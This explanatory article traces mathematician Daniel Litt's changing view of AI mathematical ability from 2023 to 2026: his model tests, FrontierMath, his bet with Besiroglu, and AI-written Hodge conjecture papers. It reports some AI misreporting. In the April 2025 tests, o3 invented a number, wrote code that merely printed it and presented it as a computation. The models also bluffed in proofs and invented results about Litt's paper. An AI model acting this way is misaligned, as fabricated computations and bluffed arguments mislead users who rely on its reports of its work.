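# How Daniel Litt's assessment of AI mathematical ability shifted, 2023 to 2025

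## Daniel Litt and language models before 2025

Daniel Litt is a mathematician at the University of Toronto. He works in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, and in number theory, the study of whole numbers. Since 2020 he has also tested language models on mathematics and published his findings, mostly on the social network X. In 2023 he was mocking a chatbot's false proofs. In March 2025 he bet that AI would not be writing first-rate mathematics papers by 2030, but by February 2026 he expected to lose.

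Litt is a research mathematician, not an AI specialist. He was born in 1988 and received his doctorate in 2015. By January 2026 he had published one paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, and a few in comparable journals. These details come from a long Epoch AI interview, *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. The interviewer, Greg Burnham, said he pays attention to Litt because Litt seems to be making an honest effort not to move the goalposts, which here means deciding that a problem was never hard once a machine has solved it. Litt called the temptation to do this huge. He guards against it by asking whether he would be excited if a human had written the same proof.

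Litt is just as wary of users' claims about how much the models help them. In the same interview, he said these reports were probably inaccurate, because a new tool is fun and few users test it carefully. Finding the right lemma in a paper a little faster saves time but doesn't supply a good idea, and Litt thinks good ideas are scarcer than time.

Litt usually tests the models on open problems from his own research, which is a severe test. He guesses that fewer than twenty people are actively working on one of his favourites, the p-curvature conjecture. In *AI for Mathematics*, the mathematician Siddhartha Gadgil (2025) named Litt as someone whose experiments he follows, and argued that fields like algebraic geometry should be the hardest for AI systems because so much there builds on earlier work. Litt agrees that his field is a bad one for the models. He told Epoch AI that they were much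 better at inequalities, and that colleagues in optimization might well be getting more out of them. His assessments are therefore probably too low as estimates of what AI can do across mathematics as a whole.

### Models, answers and proofs

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, and adding it to the text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a language model further trained to answer questions in conversation.

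A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced the first prominent one, o1, on 12 September 2024. These models are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens the kinds of working that tend to succeed. Working at length lets the model try an approach, drop it and start another, which ordinary chatbots in 2023 seldom did unless asked.

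Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Most mathematical benchmarks score final answers, because a computer can check them instantly, but mathematicians mostly care about proofs. A proof is an argument in which every step follows from what came before, so the conclusion must be true. A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has yet proved, and a lemma is a smaller result proved on the way to a bigger one.

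The difference between an answer and a proof matters for nearly everything Litt has said about AI. For example, the first few sums of odd numbers are 1, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, which are the squares of 1, 2 and 3. Anyone who spots the pattern can correctly say that the first hundred odd numbers add up to 100², or 10,000, without having proved anything. The proof is that going from n² to (n + 1)² adds exactly 2n + 1, which is the next odd number, so the pattern always continues.

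Other patterns do fail. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. This was disproved only in 1966, when a computer search found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Litt has applied this distinction to AI benchmarks himself. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard passed on Litt's explanation in the online chat of the Lean community (2025), whose members write proofs that a computer can check. According to Litt, language models sometimes get hard "what is this number" questions right because guessing the number can be much easier than proving that it is correct.

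### First attempts, 2020 to 2022

Litt began using language models in July 2020 with GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest. OpenAI was still restricting access to it, but a text-adventure game called AI Dungeon ran on it. A player typed what a character said or did and the model continued the story, so a persistent player could introduce some mathematics and see how the model responded. In the 2026 podcast *A Glimpse into the AI Era of Math with Daniel Litt*, the mathematician Tai-Danae Bradley also traces his use of these models to a Dungeons and Dragons game.

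Litt first got a correct proof from a language model in April 2022. It was a proof of Fermat's little theorem, which states that a prime number p divides aᵖ − a for any whole number a. For example, if p = 5 and a = 2, then 2⁵ − 2 = 30, which is a multiple of 5.

The usual proof has two cases. If a is a multiple of p, then so is aᵖ, and both leave remainder 0 when divided by p. Otherwise, dividing a, 2a, 3a, ..., (p − 1)a by p leaves the remainders 1, 2, 3, ..., p − 1 in some order. The product of these multiples, aᵖ⁻¹ × (p − 1)!, therefore leaves the same remainder as (p − 1)!. Since p does not divide (p − 1)!, that factor cancels, so aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1. Multiplying by a shows that aᵖ leaves the same remainder as a.

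Students learn this argument in a first course on number theory, and it appears in many textbooks and web pages. A model that reproduces it may be doing little more than reciting. Still, this proof was correct throughout, and even a recited proof can go wrong at any line.

Litt has since said that he did not expect, at that stage, that language models would be useful for research any time soon. The evidence for these early years is thin and rests largely on his recollections in 2026, when he already knew how things had turned out. He seems to have left no forecast from 2020 or 2022 with a number and a date, like those he made later. His low expectations do fit well with his posts from 2023.

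### The cube root of 27

On 29 September 2023, Litt posted a thread on X in which ChatGPT gives a false proof that the cube root of 27 is irrational, meaning that it cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers. The cube root of 27 is 3, which is a whole number and therefore rational.

A real proof that the cube root of 2 is irrational can start by supposing that it equals a/b, a fraction in lowest terms. Then a³ = 2b³, so a³ is even, and therefore a is even. Writing a = 2c gives 8c³ = 2b³, or b³ = 4c³, so b is even too. But the numerator and denominator of a fraction in lowest terms cannot both be even, so no such fraction exists.

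For 27, the same argument gives the correct cube root. If a/b is the cube root of 27, then a³ = 27b³, so 3 divides a. Writing a = 3c gives 27c³ = 27b³, so c = b and a/b = 3. There is no contradiction, so concluding that the root is irrational requires a false step.

Later in the conversation, ChatGPT computed the cube root of 27 as 3, retracted its claim, and then defended itself.

ChatGPT correctly calculated that the cube root of 27 is 3, but this did not reliably lead it to abandon its contradictory proof that the cube root of 27 is irrational. A student who worked out the value would cross out the proof immediately and would not bring it back two minutes later.

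A language model writes by producing likely continuations of text, which may explain this behavior. Nearly all texts that set out to prove a cube root irrational follow the pattern above and succeed, because their writers picked numbers for which it works. A request for such a proof therefore makes that pattern likely, whatever the number. A request for the value makes "3" likely, and an objection from the user makes an apology or a justification likely. Each reply can look reasonable given the previous message while the conversation as a whole contradicts itself. This is an interpretation, since one thread cannot show what went on inside the model, but it suggests why Litt had so little use for these systems at the time. An error in a sum is easy to catch with another tool, but a proof from a system that can produce both a statement and its opposite has to be checked line by line, and for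 a research problem that can take longer than finding a proof oneself.

In his essay *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited "a recent series of posts on X" in which Litt had documented a variety of mathematical errors. Marcus does not say which posts he meant. The essay's date is uncertain, but it cannot be earlier than September 2023, when the paper it criticises came out, so the posts may well include the cube-root thread.

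Marcus was writing about multiplication. In that paper, a model specially trained on 50 million arithmetic examples got about 85% of five-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell as the numbers grew. ChatGPT got about 5% right. Marcus concluded that language models on their own were stuck, and that some hybrid with other software might do better. That is plainly sensible for multiplication, since a calculator gets every problem right, but a hybrid would have helped less with the cube root of 27, where the right number was already on the screen.

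### From o1 to o3

The record of Litt's views is again sparse for most of 2024. OpenAI announced o1 that September and reported that it placed among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad. Every answer on that exam is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the result is weak evidence of an ability to write proofs. There seems to be no dated post by Litt assessing o1.

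That month, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) copied onto his blog an assessment of o1 by Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. Tao found that o1 could reach a correct and well-written solution with plenty of hints and prodding, but that it did not come up with the key ideas itself and made some serious mistakes. He compared the experience to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and considered earlier models closer to an incompetent one.

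In January 2026, Litt told Epoch AI that the real change with reasoning models was that they could apply well-known techniques very reliably, and that this had surprised him. He did not say when he first noticed it, so the remark does not show what he thought in 2024.

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024. In *o3 oh my*, the blogger Zvi quotes Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, who said that o3 was made by scaling up the reinforcement learning used for o1. Its score of about 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored about 2%, caught mathematicians' attention.

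FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard, original problems that mathematicians wrote for the research institute Epoch AI, which had launched it the month before. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), and the hardest take days. Most of the problems are private, so models cannot get the answers from the web. In Epoch's own tests, a model can reason and run code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. The model scores one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, and no one grades its reasoning.

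Litt responded on 22 December, calling the result incredible and noting that he was judging from the five problems then public.

A mathematician can learn from five problems what sort of question the benchmark contains, but not which quarter of the private problems o3 had solved. It makes a large difference whether those were the easiest ones or a range that included some of the hardest.

The o3 result also called for caution because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, had exclusive access to part of it, and ran the test itself. Epoch made the funding public only on the day of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* states that Epoch had no part in the test and suggests that OpenAI's figures might differ from Epoch's because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold (the software that runs a model and manages its attempts), more computing time for each problem, or a different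 selection of problems. If OpenAI used the 180-problem version that Epoch mentions, 25% is about 45 correct answers and 2% is three or four.

The problems also contained errors. In June 2026 Epoch published a revision that addressed errors in 42% of them, but the set had grown by then, so the rate may have been different among the problems o3 faced. It is also unclear whether the errors raised or lowered o3's score, although a wrong answer key would mostly lower a model's score, since correct solutions would rarely match the wrong answers. The errors make the 25% score approximate, but the jump from 2% to 25% still doesn't look like an accident.

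Litt's reaction in December 2024 differs greatly from the cube-root thread of fifteen months earlier, but the two concern different abilities. In 2023 he was looking at proofs, and at a chatbot that could not keep its own statements consistent. FrontierMath grades final answers. A model could score much higher on it and still write arguments that a mathematician would reject, so the score did little to address his earlier complaint.

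Litt also could not check for himself, because OpenAI had announced o3 without releasing it. The first model of that generation he could try on his own questions was the smaller o3-mini, which OpenAI released at the end of January 2025. Within days he was calling it useful for research.

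## Early 2025: models he found useful, and what benchmark scores left out

On 1 February 2025 Litt tried o3-mini-high, which is o3-mini set to spend the longest time on each question. It solved some problems in arithmetic geometry, the field where algebraic geometry meets number theory, that no earlier model he had tested had solved. But its answer about the polynomial x⁵ − x − 1 was badly wrong. It included a false factorization and the false claim that the roots can be written in radicals, meaning with only rational numbers, the four operations of arithmetic, and square roots, cube roots and so on.

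The roots of x⁵ − x − 1 can't be written in radicals. Every equation of degree four or less has a formula in radicals, but around 1830 Évariste Galois found a test that many equations of degree five fail. The test depends on which rearrangements of the roots preserve every algebraic relation among them. For x⁵ − x − 1, all 120 rearrangements do. Each radical in an expression for the roots would have to reduce this collection of rearrangements in a particular way. That soon becomes impossible, because half of the 120 form a group that no radical can reduce further.

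The false factorization is easier to check, since anyone can multiply out the claimed factors. In fact, no factorization with rational coefficients exists. Any such factorization would still hold if we kept only remainders on division by 5. There (x + 1)⁵ equals x⁵ + 1, so replacing x by x + 1 leaves x⁵ − x − 1 unchanged. Its roots are therefore r, r + 1, r + 2, r + 3 and r + 4 for some r. If some but not all of these were the roots of a factor, their sum would be one of the remainders 0 to 4, and so r would be one too. But every such remainder satisfies r⁵ = r, so r⁵ − r − 1 would equal −1 rather than 0.

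This polynomial is a standard textbook example of one that is not solvable by radicals. The model had handled questions from Litt's own field and made a mistake on algebra course material on the same day. Litt still judged that it had passed "the threshold of genuine usefulness".

Litt gave his reasons in a post that Willison (2025) copied onto his blog the same day. He argued that any source on a difficult subject, whether a colleague, a search engine or a published paper, will be wrong or incomplete somewhere. A colleague may answer a question from intuition, notice that the answer doesn't quite make sense, and go back and forth with the questioner until they reach something correct. This can get to the key point faster than reading a difficult 50-page paper. Litt found o3-mini-high "orders of magnitude less useful" for this than an expert colleague, though it covered many more subjects.

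The argument depends on the conversation converging, which the cube-root exchange of 2023 never did. It also depends on who is asking, since Litt was calling models useful to someone who could catch their errors. He could see at once that the claim about x⁵ − x − 1 was false, but a student who had not yet learned Galois theory might have believed it.

On 4 and 18 February, Litt also tried Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web for several minutes and then writes a report with citations. He has most consistently seen some benefit from AI when searching the literature. In January 2026, he told Epoch AI that the models had become better than Google or Google Scholar for at least some searches, but that he would be skeptical of a productivity gain of more than a percent or two.

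### The April tests

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. Litt tested them the next day and posted the results for each task. He judged them by their marginal value over Googling, meaning how much they offer a mathematician who already has a search engine. By this standard, a model adds very little when it correctly explains a well-known theorem, and it is less useful than a search when its explanation is wrong.

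The best result came when Litt asked for a 2×2 matrix of whole numbers that can be diagonalized over the rational numbers and modulo every prime, but not over the whole numbers. Diagonalizing a matrix means choosing coordinates in which it only stretches each axis. Over the whole numbers, the change of coordinates and its inverse must both have whole-number entries. Other models typically gave false proofs that no such matrix exists. The new model used its tools to search for an example and found one.

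The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 4) can be diagonalized modulo every prime but not over the integers. It multiplies (1, 0) by 0 and (1, 2) by 4. Those factors differ modulo every odd prime, so the matrix can be diagonalized there, and modulo 2 it is zero and so already diagonal. But integer combinations of (1, 0) and (1, 2) never reach (0, 1), because their second coordinate is always even. A few minutes of trial and error can turn up such a matrix, and anyone can check it, so the task suits a model that can run code.

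The models also did well on problems from the exam Litt was giving that day and from the semester's homework, as o1 and o3-mini had before them. He thought the answers would certainly pass and might earn an A. But a few of the proofs contained bluffs, which he considered a bad sign for research, where nobody has an answer key and a bluff in the middle of an argument can go unnoticed.

Then he asked for proofs of a few basic lemmas from a paper he was writing, and every proof was fatally flawed. The lemmas were routine by his standards, but because the paper was unfinished, there was no published proof under the same name to imitate.

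The model did worse, in a way, on a question about the lines on a random cubic surface over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements, such as the remainders on division by a prime). A smooth cubic surface contains exactly 27 lines if we allow coordinates from larger fields. The model correctly identified the question as one about the symmetry group of those lines. It then made up a number, wrote code that did little more than print it, and presented the output as the result of a computation. This would have given no warning to a reader who trusts numbers that come from code. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had done much the same.

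When Litt asked the model for comments on his latest paper, it invented results and made remarks that didn't seem to correspond to anything in the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better at this task.

The model had mixed results with published mathematics. It could not reliably state a theorem of Nicholas Katz on the p-curvature conjecture and never summarized the proof correctly, although good expositions exist. It recognized and cited a difficult theorem of Jean-Pierre Serre, where earlier models had offered wrong elementary proofs, but its sketch of the argument was nonsense. It also mentioned algebraic integers, the right tool, but could not use them to prove the standard fact that the dimension of an irreducible complex representation of a finite group divides the number of elements in the group. Litt found this failure surprising because the answer is easy to Google.

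OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that, with a Python tool, o4-mini scored 99.5% and o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 edition of AIME, the answer-only olympiad qualifying exam on which OpenAI had tested o1. Litt's set of questions is too small and informal to give a comparable success rate, but it shows that a model with a nearly perfect score on answers could fail at every one of a working mathematician's routine lemmas.

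### The problem with 3264 conics

Litt had already explained on 8 March why he would not read too much into benchmark scores, using a FrontierMath problem he had written as his example. The scores themselves were also hard to interpret at that point. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool, while Epoch measured 11% for the public version.

The answer to Litt's problem is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/3264, or about 8.668. It combines a famous count from geometry with an average over permutations.

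Conics are curves with equations of degree two, such as circles, ellipses and hyperbolas. The problem is to count the conics tangent to five given conics in general position. In 1848 Jakob Steiner gave the answer as 7776, or 6⁵, because being tangent to a given conic is a condition of degree six. But his total was too high because it included lines counted twice, which satisfy his equations without being genuine solutions. Michel Chasles published the correct number, 3264, in 1864.

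One way to get 3264 is to start with simpler conditions. Exactly one conic passes through five given points. If we replace the points one at a time with lines that the conic must touch, the number of solutions goes 1, 2, 4, 4, 2, 1. For counting purposes, touching a given conic counts as twice "passes through a point" plus twice "touches a line". Multiplying out five such conditions gives 2⁵ × (1 + 5×2 + 10×4 + 10×4 + 5×2 + 1) = 32 × 102 = 3264.

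The sum of reciprocals 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n is the average number of cycles in a random permutation of n objects. A permutation moves each object to the place of another or leaves it where it is, and following one object until it returns to its start traces out a cycle. We can build a random permutation by adding objects one at a time. The k-th object either starts its own cycle, with probability 1/k, or joins an existing cycle right after one of the k − 1 objects already there. Adding the probabilities of starting a new cycle gives the expected number of cycles, 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. For example, the six permutations of three objects have 11 cycles in total, so the average is 11/6, which equals 1 + 1/2 + 1/3.

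Working over a finite field connects the two facts. If five conics are chosen at random with coefficients among the remainders modulo a large prime p, there are normally still 3264 conics tangent to all five, but most of these 3264 have coefficients in larger fields. Raising every coefficient to the p-th power permutes the 3264 solutions. If all permutations occur equally often in the long run, the average number of cycles approaches Litt's sum.

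The hard part is proving that this condition holds. Joe Harris did so in 1979, showing that the symmetry group of this problem contains every permutation of the 3264 conics. A solver who only has to submit a number can skip the proof and assume that every permutation occurs, which is natural because nothing obvious ties the conics to one another. The assumption is correct here, but it would be wrong for the 27 lines on a cubic surface. Some of those lines meet and others don't, and any symmetry must preserve which lines meet, so no symmetry can swap two lines and leave the other 25 fixed.

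A model that gets about 8.668 may therefore have recalled the number 3264 (which is in the title of a well-known textbook), guessed the symmetry group, and quoted a formula from elementary probability. A person who did not know these facts would have to do a lot of work. Litt acknowledged that when he wrote the problem, he had not fully taken in the requirement that answers be hard to guess.

### How much can a solver guess?

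One weak problem is little evidence about a benchmark with hundreds, and the public examples vary widely. One problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* is to find a polynomial p of degree 19 such that the curve p(x) = p(y) breaks into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. Further conditions determine p uniquely, and the answer is p(19), a 25-digit number.

Most of the published solution is a proof that only one family of polynomials can work. It turns the question into one about permutations of 19 objects, uses a theorem of William Burnside to restrict the possible groups, and arrives at the Chebyshev polynomials, which express the cosine of a multiple of an angle in terms of the cosine of the angle. Someone who already knows those polynomials can start with them. If x = 2 cos θ, the required polynomial takes the value 2 cos 19θ, which does not change when θ moves by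 a nineteenth of a full turn. This is why the curve splits into one line and nine curves of degree two.

OpenAI published a model's working on this problem. The model identifies the polynomial by another name, a Dickson polynomial, confirms that it meets the conditions, and plans to compute p(19) in Python. The checking is real mathematics, and the answer is right. But the question is guaranteed to have a single answer, so any polynomial that meets the conditions must be the right one, and the model doesn't have to prove that no other polynomial meets them.

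This sort of shortcut fails on some other problems. In the public example that Epoch rates easiest, the task is to count the solutions to x³y + y³z + z³x = 0, up to scaling, over a field with 5¹⁸ elements. Over fields with 5, 25 and 125 elements, a computer finds 6, 26 and 126. Extrapolating gives 5¹⁸ + 1, which is wrong because the pattern breaks at 5⁶. The true count is 5¹⁸ + 6 × 5⁹ + 1, more than eleven million higher.

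Litt made the same point about a harder public problem, and its author objected. The problem asks for the share of primes modulo which the powers of 2 take longer than the powers of 3 to return to 1. Modulo 11, for example, 2 takes ten steps and 3 takes five. Litt reported getting the first three digits of the answer "with no thinking at all" by telling GPT-4o what to compute, although he noted that proving the answer would be harder. Olli Jaerviniemi, who wrote the problem, replied that he had asked for six digits with simulation in mind. He had spent 20 to 30 hours preparing the problem.

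Jaerviniemi has the stronger argument. If primes behave like a random sample, testing a million of them gives about three correct digits, and each further digit takes a hundred times as many primes, so six digits would take around a trillion. A solver with limited computing power therefore needs exact formulas, as in Epoch's solution, but those formulas only have to be correct. As Jaerviniemi himself said, the ideas in the problem are fairly routine, and solving it takes more care than insight.

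### Knowledge and reasoning

Litt argues more generally that a model can often answer from memory what a person would have to work out. Mathematicians judge a problem's difficulty by how long it would take them, and much of that time may go into finding the right theorem in a neighboring field. A model trained on that field's literature can skip the search without reasoning any better. The same benchmark score is therefore weaker evidence of research ability in a model than in a person, because research eventually requires more than looking up known theorems.

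He described the pattern to Epoch AI in January 2026. He said that when a model was asked to prove something in algebraic geometry, it mostly looked for the statement or something close to it in the literature, and perhaps added one or two steps of reasoning. He thought a graduate student with the same knowledge could do far more with it, but said this was only an impression. Epoch AI had seen something similar in another company's model. Its *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, which xAI commissioned, found that Grok 4 was good at involved computations but relied on background knowledge and favored low-level grinding.

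Epoch's study of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google system related to the one that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, offers a better test. Each FrontierMath problem has ratings for the background knowledge it requires, the creativity needed to find the key idea, and the execution needed to carry that idea through to an answer. Deep Think's scores fell as the background and execution ratings rose, but did not track the creativity ratings.

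This fits half of Litt's argument very well. If a model recalls the key idea or guesses its way past it, the hours a person would need to find that idea should have little effect on the model's performance, which is what happened. The benchmark apparently measured knowledge and stamina more than invention. But the result also suggests that the models could not readily recall the whole literature, since otherwise problems that required more background would have been only slightly harder for them. The April tests also suggest this, since o3 could not even state Katz's theorem reliably. The creativity result calls for some caution because estimates of a problem's creativity are rough, which can hide a real relationship.

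In September 2026 Epoch declared FrontierMath's Tier 4, its 43 hardest problems, saturated, meaning that the best models now solve nearly all of them. In early 2025 one could suspect that a model had solved only the problems that happened to reduce to recall or a good guess. That is no longer plausible, so the argument has lost much of its practical use, although the benchmark has never required proofs.

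Newer tests require proofs or use questions that have no answer in the literature. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and required a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. That would have been astonishing in April 2025, when o3 could not prove the basic lemmas in Litt's draft.

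## The March 2025 bet and his forecasts for the rest of that year

On 9 March 2025, the day after he explained the conics problem, Litt started another thread on X, making fun of claims that AI would soon be better than people at everything. He wrote that it would smell flowers for them, and then be the flower too. In the discussion that followed, he said that AI would probably be doing high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, expected it sooner and proposed a bet. According to Be Giant's August 2026 interview with Litt, *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Besiroglu put up $250 and Litt agreed to pay three times that if he lost.

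The two men agreed about where AI was heading but not about how fast it would get there. Litt thought it quite likely that AI would contribute to a top-journal paper by 2030, but he doubted that it would write one alone.

### The terms

Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. For Besiroglu to win, the best AI models of March 2030 must be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025. Nobody may give the system detailed mathematical guidance, and it may use at most $100,000 of computing per paper, with no adjustment for inflation. The research must be new, so a paper that merely passes for research doesn't count. Litt decides who wins.

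The $100,000 is a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper, so the bet is about whether AI can do this work for about what a human costs. A company that spent $10 million on one excellent paper would not meet the terms.

Traders on the site asked whether a single success would be enough. Litt replied that he understood the bet to be about a repeatable capability, but that if an AI autonomously proved the Riemann hypothesis before 2030, they should expect Besiroglu to win. He was less sure how to judge models that could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not others. He hoped the outcome would be clearer than that, but said he would lean towards Besiroglu if it wasn't, which removes much of the worry about letting one of the bettors act as judge.

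Later accounts describe the bet somewhat differently. In the February 2026 essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), Litt wrote of papers comparable to "the best few papers published in 2025", and he left out number theory and the *Annals* when summarizing the bet. The *Annals* publishes around forty papers a year, so "the best few" is a higher bar. Leaving out number theory lowers the bar, because a system could qualify in whatever field suited it best. New Scientist (2026) wrote of one paper "at the level of the best human mathematicians", which omits the requirement that the capability be repeatable. The Manifold terms are the best guide to what Litt and Besiroglu agreed, because they are the most detailed and date from the month of the bet.

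### What the odds imply

Litt risked $750 to win $250. If p is the probability that AI succeeds, his average gain in dollars is 250(1 − p) − 750p, or 250 − 1,000p. He breaks even when p is 25%. At 10% he would gain $150 on average, and at 50% he would lose $250 on average.

The odds show only that Litt put the chance at 25% or less, since someone who put it at 5% would have been even more willing to take the bet. But he later accepted 25% as a fair statement of his view. He was also telling colleagues to expect such work from AI by 2040 but probably not by 2030, which fits that figure. On these figures, he thought the 2030s were the most likely decade for it.

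Traders on Manifold were more optimistic about AI than Litt was. Besiroglu's market stood at 63% in late October 2025 and at 56% in mid-December. If the 56% figure were right, Litt's side of the bet would lose $310 on average.

That doesn't show he misjudged the odds in March, because the traders had seen nine more months of progress. The price had been much lower in the spring, and one trader, writing after Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve that May, was surprised at how far it had dropped. The traders also disagreed widely. Another put the chance in the single digits, because the models he had tried made serious mistakes whenever a question was not standard, and an *Annals* paper might need 25 pages without a serious mistake.

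### Olympiad gold

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by solving five of the six problems. Contestants must write full proofs, so these results addressed Litt's complaint about benchmarks in a way that a FrontierMath score could not.

Litt called it "immensely impressive" in posts on 20 July, which Willison copied onto his blog. But he thought it obvious that mathematics was not "solved" and that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly on the horizon. He pointed out that contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, whereas good research takes months or years.

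Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, or nearly 700 times as long as an Olympiad problem. That gap is less than ten doublings. If the length of task that models can manage doubled every six months, they would close it in just under five years, about when the bet ends. The comparison is therefore a good reason to think that research was still out of reach in July 2025, but a weaker reason to expect it to stay there.

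Litt has doubts about measuring difficulty in hours. He told Epoch AI that a professional mathematician might well take longer to solve an Olympiad problem than the best students do, and that contests draw on a limited set of techniques, while in research one tries everything. Extra hours also don't always help. He first encountered one of his favourite problems at a talk in 2016 and solved it in 2024, using an ingredient that other mathematicians had supplied only in 2023. He doubted that he would have recognised the ingredient as relevant even after a hundred years of thinking about the problem in isolation.

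Litt also asked whether the models had submitted a wrong answer to problem 6, the one they failed to solve. The problem is to cover a 2025 by 2025 grid with as few non-overlapping rectangular tiles as possible, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving the diagonal uncovered takes 4048 tiles. On 2 by 2 and 3 by 3 grids, no other arrangement uses fewer tiles than the diagonal one. But a 4 by 4 grid needs only five tiles (a two-by-two square in the middle and four dominoes around it like a pinwheel), while the diagonal arrangement takes six. Larger pinwheels save far more tiles, and the correct answer for the 2025 by 2025 grid is 2112.

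A solver who extrapolates from the smallest cases will therefore get 4048 and may produce a convincing false proof of it. Litt's question matters because a model that gives up when stuck is much more useful for research than one that bluffs, as o3 and o4-mini had on his exam in April.

### The obstacles as he saw them

In the July posts, Litt suggested that difficulties with long context, long-term planning and consistency, along with unclear rewards and a lack of training data, might be keeping AI from autonomous research. He said some of these problems might be solved soon or might have been solved already.

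The first three concern keeping a long project coherent when a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The other two concern how models learn. Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell good work from bad, which is simple for a question with a known answer but very hard for a new definition whose value may only become clear in ten years. Published papers are also poor material for learning to do research because, as Litt told Epoch AI, they convey little of the understanding behind them.

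Litt thought that the same obstacles held AI back in most other jobs, and that mathematics was very unlikely to require anything those jobs don't. No model could do a task that takes a person six months. Once models could do software projects of that length, he would not be surprised to see them do good mathematics too. The bet is therefore largely about general AI progress, on which a mathematician has no special authority.

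His interviewer, Greg Burnham, saw a tension between this and Litt's statement that the models lacked good ideas, since it isn't clear why more time would supply them. Litt agreed. A new technique may be just a hundred old ones put together, in which case time could be most of what is missing, but he did not trust his introspection enough to say so. Whenever he thought about an open problem, he first asked the models for ideas, but for deep problems he could not recall ever getting one that seemed worth pursuing.

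Litt also worried about how models would handle new concepts. A mathematician gets to know an unfamiliar object by playing with it for months, working out examples and special cases. He gave the example of Gestalten, a new kind of space that the mathematician Peter Scholze is developing. A model could find and read Scholze's paper, but in Litt's view it could not gain the same familiarity without further training, and training a new model costs far more than asking a person to learn the subject. He said it would be a sign of real change if a model made an interesting new definition, conjectured a new phenomenon or began to develop a theory.

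### Nonsense about the Hodge conjecture

In autumn 2025 Litt began counting papers on the Hodge conjecture, which predicts which topological features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Even stating it properly takes a good deal of training, and Litt thinks this used to protect it from cranks, who could not write anything comprehensible about it.

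In September and October, 12 or 13 papers with "Hodge conjecture" in the title or abstract appeared in the algebraic geometry section of arXiv, the site where mathematicians post papers before publication. All but one were nonsense, and about six of the authors had posted such papers more than once. Litt could not prove that language models had written them, but he thought the style made it quite clear.

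These papers had wasted only several minutes of his time, but nonsense he would once have spotted in ten seconds now took a few minutes to spot. In the worst case, the introduction was entirely reasonable, and he had to read to the middle to find statements that made no sense. He worried more about a graduate student who gets stuck on one step and lets a model fill it in with a false proof, producing a paper that could be 99% correct and still have no value.

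Litt picked a famous problem that was always likely to attract cranks, so his count doesn't show how often AI-assisted papers in general are wrong. It does show that by late 2025 models had become much better at producing text that looks like research mathematics, though he still found them unable to do such research in his field. Referees were losing fluent writing as a rough sign of competence.

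### Forecasts at the end of 2025

Epoch AI published its interview with Litt on 29 January 2026, but it probably took place in December 2025, only a couple of months before he wrote that he expected to lose the bet. His latest figures for Hodge papers were from October, and one of the interviewers suggested that models would probably saturate FrontierMath by "the end of next year", apparently meaning 2026. They also discussed problem 124 on a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems, and an AI system had solved an easier version of it around the end of November.

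Litt's estimate had not moved far from 25% by then. He said there was some chance that he had been overconfident, and that 25% felt "a little bit low". A few minutes later he said it was still about right, or perhaps should be a little higher, and then he returned to 25%. If he meant 30%, the bet would have cost him $50 on average. He admitted that he was going mostly by "vibes". He said that in AI forecasting, five years traditionally means soon, and more than five can mean anything up to never.

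He had changed his mind more about what the bet measured. He had intended it as a proxy for whether AI would have an absolute advantage over people in mathematical research, meaning it would be better at the work. Earlier in 2025 he had called the market an imperfect proxy, and now he thought the bet was a very poor one. Some mathematicians write an *Annals* paper every year, far more often than Litt, but they could not easily replace him because they know different things and think in different ways. An AI system might be like one more very productive colleague, excellent at some kinds of problem and poor at others.

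A trader on Besiroglu's market had argued the opposite. Forty *Annals* papers, the journal's yearly output, would cost $4 million at $100,000 each, so a company could buy a hundred times as many for $400 million. The trader guessed that these would be worth more than all the mathematics that people produce in a year. This argument assumes that a system able to write some *Annals* papers could write every kind. If it could write only one kind, the extra papers would soon be worth less. Litt's later experience supports this objection. When he conceded the bet early, in August 2026, he told Be Giant that the models' best work covered a small part of mathematics. He also said that no AI had yet met the bet's condition, though he expected one to do so very soon.

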